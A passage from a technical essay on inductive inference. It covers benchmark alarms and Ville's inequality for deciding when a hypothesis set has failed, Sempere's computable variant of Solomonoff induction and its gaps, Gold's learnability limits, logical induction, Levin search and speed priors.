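The benchmark is behind until the 24th toss. It leads by a factor of 19.1 after 84 tosses and 21.2 after 86, when the set has lost 93.3 bits and the benchmark 88.9. The lead builds slowly because the set loses only 1.085 bits per toss on an even split, compared with exactly 1 for a fair coin, and the benchmark first has to make up what it lost while learning the bias.

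A benchmark that assumes a fair coin would detect an even split sooner, after 52 tosses, because it has no bias to learn. But if every toss lands tails, its alarm never sounds, because it loses one bit per tail while the set's loss soon approaches 0.585 bits per tail. After 13 tails the set is ahead by 21 to 1, and its lead keeps growing.

*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* has a more extreme example of a test against the wrong rival. One hypothesis fixes the probability of success, and its rival treats every lower value as equally likely. After $n$ successes and no failures, the data favor the fixed hypothesis by $n+1$ to 1, whatever its value. After 19 straight successes, the data would therefore favor a success probability of 1% over this rival by 20 to 1, even though the 1% hypothesis predicted them terribly.

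So the benchmark has to be broad, but no computable benchmark is broad enough to catch every failure. Suppose the coin alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails. The uniform benchmark signals a failure after 86 tosses, because heads and tails are evenly split. If the reasoner then adds "fair coin" to the set, the benchmark never predicts better than "fair coin" from then on, although "alternate" would predict every toss perfectly. The same happens with any computable benchmark on its own diagonal sequence. It loses at least one bit per observation there, so it can never predict better than a set that contains only "fair coin".

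For the coin, the reasoner could simply predict with the benchmark, and after the alarm he probably should add it to his set. In harder problems, though, the benchmark might be a general-purpose file compressor or a table of past frequencies. It can show that the set misses a pattern without explaining that pattern or predicting what would happen in new circumstances.

### Checking after every toss

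A reasoner who checks a hypothesis after every toss has many opportunities to reject it by mistake. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty if we run it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If we repeat it as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, it can eventually reject almost any true hypothesis. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that statisticians have discussed this mistake since at least the 1940s. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

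They describe tests that remain valid however often we look, and the benchmark alarm is one of them. We can think of it as a bet against the set. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets at odds that are fair under the set's probabilities. If the set gives tails a probability of $q$, each unit she stakes on tails pays $1/q$ when the coin lands tails. On every toss she divides all her money between tails and heads in proportion to the benchmark's probabilities. If the benchmark gives tails a probability of $p$, a tail multiplies her money by $p/q$.

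Suppose every toss lands tails. Both predictors assign tails a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, so her money doesn't change. On the second toss, the benchmark assigns tails 2/3 and the set assigns it 5/9, which multiplies her money by 6/5. On the third, the probabilities are 3/4 and 3/5, a factor of 5/4, so she has 1.5 units. The product of these factors is $b(x)/\xi(x)$, so her wealth always equals the benchmark's lead.

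If the set's probabilities are correct, her expected factor on each toss is

$$q\cdot\frac{p}{q}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-q}=1$$

She therefore cannot expect to make money, even if she decides along the way when to stop. Suppose she stops once she has 20 units. Her expected final wealth is at most 1, and it is also at least 20 times her chance of reaching 20 units, so that chance is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It covers an unlimited number of checks, so the reasoner never has to decide in advance how long to watch the coin.

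If one of the two hypotheses is true and each was equally likely to be, the set's probabilities are correct, and the chance of a false alarm, averaged over the two hypotheses, is at most 5%. This bound also holds for each hypothesis separately, because swapping heads and tails turns one into the other and leaves the benchmark unchanged. With unequal priors, the bound for a true hypothesis with prior $w$ is only $1/(20w)$, which is greater than 1 and so guarantees nothing if $w$ is 1%. Universal inference avoids this problem by comparing the benchmark with the hypothesis that best fits the data so far, instead of with the mixture. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% whichever hypothesis is true.

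| Alarm | Every toss tails | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform benchmark leads the set by 20 to 1 | 13 tosses | 86 tosses |
| Uniform benchmark leads the set by 100 to 1 | 17 tosses | 116 tosses |
| Uniform benchmark leads the best-fitting hypothesis by 20 to 1 | 15 tosses | 86 tosses |
| Fair-coin benchmark leads the set by 20 to 1 | never | 52 tosses |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 cuts the bound on false alarms to 1% and delays the alarm by 4 tosses in one case and 30 in the other. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a search takes. In science a false rejection may end up in print, but in the just-in-time loop it only starts an unnecessary search, and the old hypotheses stay in the set. If a search takes little work, a threshold well below 20 may be reasonable.

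A reasoner who is slow to notice a failure incurs extra log loss on every observation, but sometimes this loss is negligible. With the coin that lands tails 60% of the time, the uniform benchmark needs about 540 tosses to lead by 20 to 1. The alarm eventually goes off, as it does whenever the benchmark learns the true bias and the set cannot, but by then the reasoner is losing only about 0.014 bits per toss. If he doesn't mind losses that small, he can also require the lead to exceed, say, 0.05 bits per toss before he starts a search.

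A long record of success can also delay the alarm. Suppose the coin follows "2/3 tails" for 3,000 tosses, with exactly 2,000 tails, and then lands tails every time. After the first 3,000 tosses, the benchmark is about 4.5 bits behind and its predictions have settled near 2/3. It then takes about 280 tails in a row to sound the alarm, compared with 13 at the start.

The gambler can guard against this by saving some of her money for later. At each toss $s$ she starts a separate series of bets with $1/(s(s+1))$ of the original unit, which is half at the first toss, a sixth at the second and a twelfth at the third. Each series uses a fresh benchmark that ignores all earlier tosses. These stakes add up to one, and the money she has not yet bet keeps its value, so Ville's inequality still applies. The stake for toss 3,001 is about one nine-millionth of a unit, but it grows by almost half with each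 tail and reaches 20 units within 57 tails. If the coin lands tails from the beginning, splitting the money delays the alarm by at most two tosses.

### Checking a model without a rival

Statisticians have long had ways to reject a model without naming an alternative. Gelman and Shalizi follow George Box and Donald Rubin in recommending posterior predictive checks. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets the same size as the real one, and compares them with the real data by eye or by some numerical summary. If almost no simulated data set is as extreme as the real one, the model fails to capture some feature of the data.

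After 13 tails, the fitted set produces 13 tails in only about 0.5% of simulations, which is a clear sign of trouble. After 43 tails and 43 heads, the result depends on how the reasoner summarizes the data. If he uses the number of tails, about half the simulations have more than 43 and half have fewer, so nothing looks wrong. If he uses the gap between tails and heads, only about one simulation in 1,800 has a gap of zero, because both hypotheses predict a lopsided result. He needs no benchmark, but he has to think of a summary that would reveal the failure. The check also doesn't by itself correct for looking at the data repeatedly, and Gelman and Shalizi mention a dispute over whether such checks are too weak to detect many failures.

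Their own work on American voting looks much like Sempere's loop. Their first model let states differ in how Republican they were overall, but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they wanted to include ethnic groups after the 2008 election, this model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

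Gelman and Shalizi think this is the right way to use Bayesian methods. In social science every model is false, and with enough data any of them will fail a test, so a check is valuable mainly for showing how the model fails. Graphs are better for this than the benchmark alarm, which gives the reasoner a single number and little idea of where to search. Gelman and Shalizi also remark that a much cruder loop can work surprisingly well in some circumstances. It keeps a randomly chosen model until the model's accumulated error gets too big, then picks another at random.

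The psychologist John Kruschke agrees that the posterior shows only which of the available values are "less bad" than the others, and that we need to check whether the least bad one fits. But his reply, *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013), argues that this check should be Bayesian too. The benchmark alarm is Bayesian, since it compares the probabilities that two mixtures gave to the same data. I would use the benchmark to decide when to search, because its false alarms are under control, and graphs to decide where to search.

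### Hypotheses that leave some probabilities open

Infra-Bayesianism handles the lack of a true hypothesis differently, by allowing hypotheses that do not specify every probability. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is meant for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards, when none of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected payoff over that set. A single hypothesis could be that the probability of tails is between 1/3 and 2/3 on each toss, which is true of a fair coin. Suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if the next toss lands tails. After a lucky run of tails from a fair coin, Sempere's reasoner would pay almost 2/3 for this ticket, which is worth 1/2. An agent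 with the interval hypothesis would pay at most 1/3, so it would not lose money on average, though it would turn down many good bets. But if the coin always lands tails, the interval hypothesis is false too, and the agent would need a wider interval or a new hypothesis.

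## Searching for a better hypothesis by running programs in order

In his first post, Sempere only guessed that just-in-time Bayesianism could reach the correct hypothesis about any computable phenomenon in finite time. In March 2023 he offered an algorithm and a short proof in *A computable version of Solomonoff induction*. The algorithm gets each new hypothesis by taking the next program from a fixed list. A footnote in his first draft, *A computable version of Solomoff induction* (2023), adds the assumption that each program on the list is simpler than the next.

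1. Start with a finite set of programs from the top of the list.
2. If none of them reproduces the bits seen so far, run the next program on the list and compare its output with those bits. Continue down the list until a program fits.
3. Observe the next bit and drop every program that failed to predict it. If none is left, go back to step 2.

For the proof, let $T_j$ be the first program on the list that prints the whole sequence. No earlier program does, so Sempere infers that each must print a wrong bit at some point, and the algorithm then discards it. Only finitely many programs come before $T_j$, so the search eventually reaches it and stays there.

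### The algorithm on the toy programs

The toy programs, from shortest to longest, are "repeat 0", "repeat 01", "repeat 0100" and "print 010, then 1s". Suppose the data are 01000100… and the algorithm holds one program at a time. "Repeat 0" fails at the second bit, so the algorithm switches to "repeat 01", which fails at the fourth. It then switches to "repeat 0100", which fits those four bits and all later ones, so the algorithm makes only two errors.

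These predictions are much worse as probabilities. A single program gives the next bit a probability of 0 or 1, so each of the two errors costs an infinite log loss. Sempere points out that the algorithm gives the correct bit a probability of zero just before it reaches $T_j$. He suggests holding several programs that fit the data, as many as time and memory allow, and letting them vote. With $n$ programs, the probability that the next bit is 1 is then

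$$\frac1n\,\bigl|\{\,i : T_i\text{ prints a 1 next}\,\}\bigr|$$

After 010, three toy programs remain and two of them print a 1 next, so the vote gives 1 a probability of 2/3. The Solomonoff weights give it 9/11 because "repeat 01" has more weight than the two longer programs.

The vote also swings more as the set grows:

| Programs held after 010 | Vote for a 1 | Weighted by length |
|---|---|---|
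| repeat 01 | 1 | 1 |
| repeat 01, repeat 0100 | 1/2 | 8/10 |
| repeat 01, repeat 0100, print 010 then 1s | 2/3 | 9/11 |

Weighting the programs by length instead of taking a vote would be easy, but the loss would still be infinite when all the programs in the set agree on the next bit and are wrong. According to Sempere, holding one program at a time gets through the list fastest, while holding many gives better probabilities but takes more computation for every bit.

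### Programs that fall silent

The proof has a gap, because a program can fail to print the whole sequence without ever printing a wrong bit. It can print some correct bits and then run forever without printing another. The 4-bit search program from the toy case, which comes just before "repeat 0100" on the list, does this if its search never succeeds. If the data are 01000100…, the algorithm reaches the search program after the fourth bit, runs it to check its fourth bit, and waits forever.

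Sempere's second version deals with such programs by adding a time budget of $s$ seconds and a cache for slow programs. In each round, the algorithm drops the programs that have printed a wrong bit and caches those that have not printed enough. It runs the next program on the list for $s$ seconds, then raises $s$ by one and runs every cached program for one more second. It repeats this until some program has reproduced all the data. This is an inefficient way to divide computing time. If the successful program is 100th on the list and needs 1,000 seconds, the search takes about 1,000 rounds. By then the algorithm may have run 1,000 programs for 1,000 seconds each, or a million seconds in total.

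The second version gets past the search program and finds "repeat 0100", but it doesn't always find the simplest program. Suppose the data are 010111… and the search succeeds, but only after a very long time. "Repeat 01" fails at the fifth bit, the search program goes into the cache, "repeat 0100" fails, and "print 010, then 1s" fits the data forever. The budget then stops growing, so the search program stays in the cache, even though it prints the same sequence as "print 010, then 1s" and is shorter. The predictions are still right because the longer program is also correct.

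Running time matters when every correct program is slow. Suppose one new bit arrives per day, and the only correct program takes 1 second for its first bit, 2 for its second, 4 for its third and so on. Even on a computer of its own, it prints its 21st bit after the real one has arrived. From then on its bits still match the data but come too late to predict it, and after a year it has printed only 24 of the 365 bits.

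Pausing the observations while the computer searches does not always help, because a wrong program may reproduce the past data sooner than the right one. For any $n$ bits of data, the list contains a program that stores those bits, prints them and then prints 0s. It is not much longer than $n$ bits, so it is roughly number $2^n$ on the list, and the time budget is a similar number of seconds when the search gets there. If every correct program needs far longer than that, the algorithm accepts a stored table or some other quick fit after each failure and never reaches a correct program.

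Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe the general dilemma in *Learning Recursive Functions*. A learner has a program that fits the past but has not yet printed the next bit, and then finds a second program that fits all the data. Switching is a mistake if the first program is right but slow, and waiting is a mistake if it will never print again. No algorithm can always tell which is the case, because that would solve the halting problem.

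### Gold's limit on what a learner can identify

E. Mark Gold studied this kind of learning in the 1960s. In his model, the learner sees a sequence one bit at a time and names a program after each bit. It identifies the sequence in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same program and that program prints the whole sequence. Gold also described the strategy of naming the first program on a fixed list that agrees with the bits seen so far. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* calls a learner that does this an enumerator. Sempere's first algorithm is an enumerator when it holds one program at a time.

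Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every computable sequence. "Gold's theorem" more often refers to a different result from the same 1967 paper, about learning a language without being told which sentences are wrong. Johnson (2004) describes how that result has played a large part in arguments over whether children are born with knowledge of language.

To prove the result about sequences, suppose some computable learner identifies all of them. Let $p$ be the program the learner outputs after seeing some string $x$. If endless 0s follow $x$, the learner must settle on a program that prints $x$ and then 0s. If endless 1s follow, it must settle on one that prints $x$ and then 1s. The program $p$ cannot print both sequences, so a long enough run of 0s or of 1s must make the learner output a different program. We try longer and longer runs of each until one changes the learner's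 output, and add that run to $x$. We then repeat this with the longer string, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner changes its output infinitely often, so it does not identify the sequence.

Sempere's second version fails on its own sequence of this kind because of running time. A program can print the sequence by simulating the algorithm step by step to determine which run to add next. But the algorithm gives this program only part of its computing time, so the simulation falls behind and the next bit is never ready when the algorithm needs it.

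Zeugmann and Zilles report a stronger result by the Latvian mathematician Janis Barzdin. Even a learner that may keep switching forever between different correct programs cannot succeed on every computable sequence. Barzdin's proof uses two sets that are each easy to learn, the sequences with finitely many 1s and the "self-describing" sequences. In a self-describing sequence, the number of 0s before the first 1 gives the list position of a program that prints the sequence, so a learner only has to count those 0s and name the program. No computable learner can learn both sets together, so adding hypotheses can make a learning problem unsolvable.

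Sempere's claim would be true if the algorithm could compute forever between one bit and the next. For the first $n$ bits, it would run all programs in parallel and output the earliest one on the list that had reproduced those bits so far. For each $n$, this answer can only change to an earlier program, so it eventually settles. Each of the finitely many programs before $T_j$ either prints a wrong bit or stops printing, so for large enough $n$, the answer settles on $T_j$. This procedure uses two nested limits, an inner one over computing time and an outer one over $n$. Schubert (1974) showed that a single limit is enough to find the shortest program for a finite list of data, and that two nested limits are enough for an infinite list. Gold's theorem implies that a single limit isn't enough for an infinite list.

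### What survives with a bound on running time

We can repair the proof if we know a computable bound $t(n)$ on the number of steps a correct program needs for the $n$-th bit. When a program exceeds the bound, the algorithm stops waiting and treats its next bit as a 0. The correct program may exceed the bound on finitely many early bits, so the list includes each program many times, with different allowances for those bits. Every entry on this list gives a next bit, so an entry that does not match the whole sequence must eventually give a wrong one. Sempere's argument then works, and the algorithm reaches a correct entry after finitely many errors. The observations must still pause while the algorithm computes.

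Some time bound of this kind is unavoidable. Barzdin and Rusins Freivalds proved that if a computable predictor always answers and makes only finitely many errors on each sequence in a set, then a single computable time bound covers every sequence in the set. Even so, one learner can in theory handle a large class of functions. Zeugmann and Zilles note that this class can include all primitive recursive functions, which are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

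Barzdin and Freivalds also found a much better way to use such a list than trying one entry at a time. If the correct entry is in 1,000th place, the one-at-a-time method can make 999 errors before reaching it. A predictor that considers all 1,000 entries together, and always follows the majority of the remaining ones, can make at most nine errors, because each error eliminates at least half of those entries. If the correct entry's place is unknown, the predictor works through larger and larger blocks of the list, and the number of errors still grows only with the logarithm of that place. Computer scientists now call this majority method the halving algorithm.

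If a program of up to 30 bits makes no errors, a search in order may still have to try two billion others first, but a majority vote over all programs of up to 30 bits makes at most 30 errors. This supports Sempere's suggestion to hold many programs. Solomonoff induction's regret against a 30-bit program has a similar limit of 30 bits. However, the vote requires running two billion programs to make the first prediction.

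A weaker guarantee is possible without any time bound. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* presents a predictor that Karlis Podnieks described in 1975. After $n$ bits, it considers only about the first $\log_2 n$ programs on the list, which is about 20 after a million bits. It runs them side by side until one has reproduced all the data and printed another bit, and then predicts that bit. On every computable sequence, the share of wrong predictions shrinks to zero. This is because each program can cause at most one error, and the predictor adds a new program only when the amount of data has doubled.

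The method may never stop making errors, since a newly added program can reproduce the past faster than the correct one and then predict incorrectly. On some data it runs forever without making a prediction, which is how it escapes Putnam's diagonal argument. The guarantee is useless in practice for any program far down the list, because a correct program in 100th place joins the search only after about $2^{100}$ bits.

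Belot shows that if some computable predictor can learn a set of sequences, some computable Bayesian can learn it too. But on some of these sets, the Bayesian cannot become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees. So Sempere's trade-off between finding the pattern and having good probabilities remains even if we replace his vote with Bayes' rule.

### Noise and arrival

The March algorithm discards a program after one wrong bit, so it works only on data without noise. If the source is "repeat 01" but each bit has a 1% chance of being flipped, the program "repeat 01" has a 37% chance of matching the first 100 bits and a 0.004% chance of matching the first 1,000. Once that program fails, the algorithm searches for one that reproduces the flips as well. For 1,000 bits, specifying the flips adds about 81 bits to the program on average. The number of programs doubles with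 each extra bit of length, so the search takes about $2^{81}$ times as long, and the program it finds still does not help predict the next flip.

A hypothesis that allows for noise, such as "alternate, with a 1% chance of error", avoids this search because it does not have to reproduce the flips. Its expected log loss on 1,000 bits is only about 81 bits. But no single observation can refute it, so the algorithm needs another way to decide when a hypothesis has failed, such as comparing its log loss with a benchmark's.

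Even without noise, the algorithm cannot detect when it has found the right program. Zeugmann and Zilles consider learners that must announce when they have found it, and these can learn far less. Suppose a sequence is either all 0s or has a single 1 somewhere. A learner that guesses "all 0s" until it sees a 1 identifies the sequence in the limit. But after any number of 0s, the next bit may still be the 1, so the learner can never safely announce that the sequence is all 0s. Even if Sempere's algorithm finds the right program in finite time, as he says, the user can't know when to stop checking.

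### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach to uncertainty about programs that are still running. Its algorithm gives probabilities to statements of logic and arithmetic, including statements about what a program will print, while a slow separate process proves theorems. The algorithm is computable because each day it uses only a finite part of an infinite list, although Sempere, who mentioned logical induction as a related theory in *Just-in-time Bayesianism*, thought it "also seems uncomputable on account of considering all hypotheses".

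The list contains traders instead of hypotheses. Each statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. A trader is a program that takes the prices so far as input and outputs what to buy and sell. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day $n$ is at most a constant times a fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

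To set the prices, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm limits each trader's budget and combines the traders into one large trader. New traders can join over time, and in the version that *Market Logic I* describes, one joins each day. If the $k$-th trader starts with $2^{-k}$ dollars, for example, the starting budgets add up to at most \$1, however many traders join.

The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. If there is only one statement, the algorithm raises the price when the trader would buy and lowers it when the trader would sell. The trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, unless it still buys at \$1 or sells at \$0. Those trades cannot make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices also exist for many statements at once. A brute-force search finds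 prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever statements turn out to be true. Its gains over all days therefore add up to at most \$1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

One mistake eliminates a program in Sempere's algorithm, but only costs a trader some money. A trader also doesn't have to predict every bit, so it can profit from a partial pattern such as "this program never prints a number above 100". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns such patterns, often long before it could run the programs. It also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of $\pi$ being 7, if no efficient method predicts those digits better. Sempere's algorithm keeps a slow program in the cache without estimating what it will print.

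Logical inductors are also better at handling statements built to contradict them. Suppose each day has a statement that is true if its own price that day is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Like the terms of Putnam's diagonal sequence, each statement goes against the market's prediction. The prices converge to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether a price will fall above or below that. The log loss is still about one bit per statement, as Putnam's argument implies, but no efficient trader can earn unlimited money from these statements.

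In the limit of endless computation, the prices also give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as universal induction "given enough time to think". The prices on any particular day are computable, so they cannot have this property.

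The proofs give only poor bounds on how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and cannot prioritize questions when allocating computing time, and they call it "ultimately impractical".

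## Dividing computing time among programs

A computer can search through programs without getting stuck on one that never finishes if it runs many side by side and gives each a fixed share of its time. Sempere's cache of slow programs is a crude way to do this. Leonid Levin stated in a 1973 paper that an optimal method exists for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. *The New AI* suggests that he may have meant the algorithm now called Levin search, which gives an $n$-bit program a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the computing time, the same number as the program's weight in Solomonoff's prior.

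### Levin search

Suppose two programs might solve a problem and we don't know which is faster. A computer that alternates between them takes at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces Levin search by extending this idea to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the computing time. Instead, a program of $n$ bits gets a share of $2^{-n}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The shares add up to at most one because no program is the beginning of another, so the same tosses can't produce two of them.

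In practice the search runs in phases:

1. Start with phase $i=1$.
2. Run every program of $n\le i$ bits from its beginning for $2^{i-n}$ steps.
3. If a program has reproduced all the data, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, go on to phase $i+1$ and repeat from step 2.

Each phase doubles the time for every program and adds programs that are one bit longer. For example, if the data are 01000100 and the toy programs take one step per bit of output, the 5-bit program "Repeat 0100" needs 8 steps. It gets 1 step in phase 5, 2 in phase 6, 4 in phase 7 and 8 in phase 8, where the search finds it. The 4-bit program with the endless search uses 16 steps of phase 8 and causes no further delay.

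A program of $n$ bits that needs $t$ steps succeeds in the first phase $i$ with $2^{i-n}\ge t$, or $i\ge n+\log_2 t$. Phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps because the shares add up to at most one. All phases through phase $i$ together take fewer than $2^{i+1}$ steps, so the repetition adds little time. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that the last phase takes roughly half the total time.

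| Program | Steps it needs | Steps for the search, at most | At a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
| 20 bits | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 37 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 60 bits | 1,000 | 2 × 10²¹ | 75,000 years |

Adding ten bits to a program lengthens the search about as much as making the program run a thousand times longer. The factor $2^n$ does not depend on the amount of data, so theorists can call the search optimal up to a constant. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies this huge constant as the obstacle to using the search.

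Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that replaces the large multiplying factor with a large fixed amount of extra computing time. The algorithm also searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and spends most of its time running the program with the lowest proven time limit. I doubt this helps much with prediction, because no proof can show that a program will go on matching data from an unknown source.

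Changing the shares, which need not depend on length, is more useful. If program $p$ gets the share $P(p)$, the search takes about $t/P(p)$ steps. Suppose a 40-bit program contains a 30-bit part that solved an earlier problem, and the computer can refer to that part by a 10-bit name. The program shrinks to 20 bits, and the search takes 2 seconds instead of 26 days. *Algorithmic Information Theory* credits Schmidhuber with the first practical variants of Levin search, which reuse subroutines from simpler problems and adjust the shares as they go. Each search is then optimal for its current shares, but *The New AI* notes that the adjustments may not be optimal.

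### Counting running time as length

Levin search favours programs for which $n+\log_2 t$ is small. The smallest value of this sum for a given string is Levin's time-penalised complexity:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\,\{\,|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes to print $x$, so each doubling of the running time counts as one more bit. A 50-bit program that takes 1,000 steps scores about 60, while a 20-bit program that takes $10^{15}$ steps scores about 70, although the second ranks better by Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length.

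Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable, because a search in order of this score always ends, at worst when it reaches a program that stores the string. The search may take exponential time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes it as a long-standing open problem to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute $Kt$.

A just-in-time reasoner can also use the score to tell which hypotheses a failed search has ruled out. If she gives up after Levin search finishes phase 40 without success, she knows that no program that scores 40 or less fits the data.

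The search may find a stored table before a real explanation if the explanation takes too long to run. A table that stores $n$ bits of data scores a little over $n$. A 20-bit program that needs $n^2$ steps scores only about 60 after a million bits, so the search finds it long before any table. But if the program's total running time doubles with every bit, its score is about $20+n$, and the table may well come first.

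### Priors that penalise slow programs

Levin search returns a single program. For graded predictions, we can keep all the programs and reduce the weight of the slow ones. Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Its definition uses the phases of Levin search:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum runs over the programs that print $x$ within their time in phase $i$. A program of $n$ bits that needs $t$ steps first succeeds around phase $n+\log_2 t$, where $2^{-i}$ is about $2^{-n}/t$. Multiplying by the second factor of $2^{-n}$ gives the program a weight of about $2^{-2n}/t$, so its length counts twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that counts length once:

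$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Both priors rest on the assumption that whatever produces our data is unlikely to need much computing time. Under $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can compute within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$. Filan and colleagues report that Schmidhuber's prior has the same property up to a constant factor. The steps are those of the reasoner's machine, so if a physical process lasts a second but takes weeks to simulate, a speed prior penalises it for the weeks.

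In the toy case, the penalty removes the difficulty that made Solomonoff's prior $M$ impossible to compute. Suppose the data are 010, each printed bit takes one step, and the 4-bit search program would print its next 1 after a million steps. Under $M$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, the next bit is 1 with probability 13/15 if the search succeeds and 9/11 if it never does. Under $S_{Kt}$, also rescaled, the probability is about 0.818182 in both cases, because a program that takes a million steps adds almost nothing. A computer can therefore leave out long computations and limit how much they could have contributed.

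### How well the speed priors predict

Filan and colleagues measure performance by a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction, such as 1 for every wrong guess. Their main theorem covers any source whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor. Let $L$ be the expected total loss, over $n$ bits, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The extra loss from predicting with $S_{Kt}$ is at most

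$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

where $D_n$ is the expected regret of $S_{Kt}$ (measured with natural logarithms) and grows no faster than $\log n$. If $D_n$ is 30 and the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 400 more. On a sequence without randomness $L$ is zero, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically.

For Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, they could prove the logarithmic bound only for sequences without randomness. A program that reproduces random data has to contain the coin tosses behind them, and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts these twice too. On a thousand fair coin tosses, the guaranteed limit on log loss is little more than 1,000 bits for $S_{Kt}$ but about 2,000 for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which is worse than guessing. They suspected that their theorem fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on random sources but left the question open.

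The guarantee is weaker when the data come from a slow program. If program $p$ prints the data, the log loss is at most $|p|$ for $M$ and at most $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$ for $S_{Kt}$. For a 20-bit program, the limit for $M$ is therefore 20 bits, however long the program runs. If the program takes $n^2$ steps, the limit for $S_{Kt}$ is 40 bits after a thousand observations and 60 after a million. With $n^{10}$ steps, it is still only about 220 bits after a million. But if the total time doubles with every observation, the limit rises by one bit per observation, which is no better than the loss of a predictor that always assigns probability one half.

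### How long the speed priors take to compute

The two priors differ much more in computing time than their formulas suggest. These are the times Filan and colleagues prove sufficient to approximate each prior to any fixed relative accuracy:

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Data from a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
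| Sources with a proven loss bound | polynomial time, without randomness | polynomial time, with or without randomness |

To compute $S_{\text{Fast}}$, we run the phases in order and add up their contributions. After $k$ phases, the later phases can add at most $2^{-k}$ in total. Any string of $n$ bits has a prior probability of at least roughly $2^{-2n}$, because some program copies it out. So about $2n$ phases are enough, and they take on the order of $2^{2n}$ steps. With $S_{Kt}$, the possible remainder after $k$ phases shrinks only as $2/(k+1)$, because there are so many long programs and all of them might be fast. We then need about $2^n$ phases. For 20 bits of data, that is about a million phases, each at least twice as long as the one before.

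Data with a fast explanation need fewer phases. If program $p$ prints the data in $f(n)$ steps, it contributes at least about $2^{-2|p|}/f(n)$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}$, and the computation takes around $2^{2|p|}f(n)$ steps, which is polynomial in $n$ if $f$ is. The constant $2^{2|p|}$ is about a trillion for a 20-bit program. Prediction also requires the probability of the wrong next bit. A program can print that bit by running $p$ for $n$ bits and then printing the opposite of $p$'s next bit, but it has to store $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Because the exponent in $2^{-2|p|}$ doubles the program's length, these extra bits raise the time limit by a factor of about $n^4$.

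By Putnam's argument, neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all data. If a polynomial-time algorithm approximated one of them, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the algorithm's prediction would also be computable in polynomial time. The algorithm would be wrong on every bit, but the loss bounds allow only logarithmically many errors on such sequences.

A predictor can run in polynomial time if we fix limits on the sources beforehand. Filan and colleagues describe one that Vovk published in 1989. The user chooses a polynomial limit on the sources' running time and a limit on how much of its program each source may read, and the predictor learns every source within those limits. It can fail on slower sources, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial running time without the user having to choose a limit in advance.

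### Time-bounded Solomonoff induction

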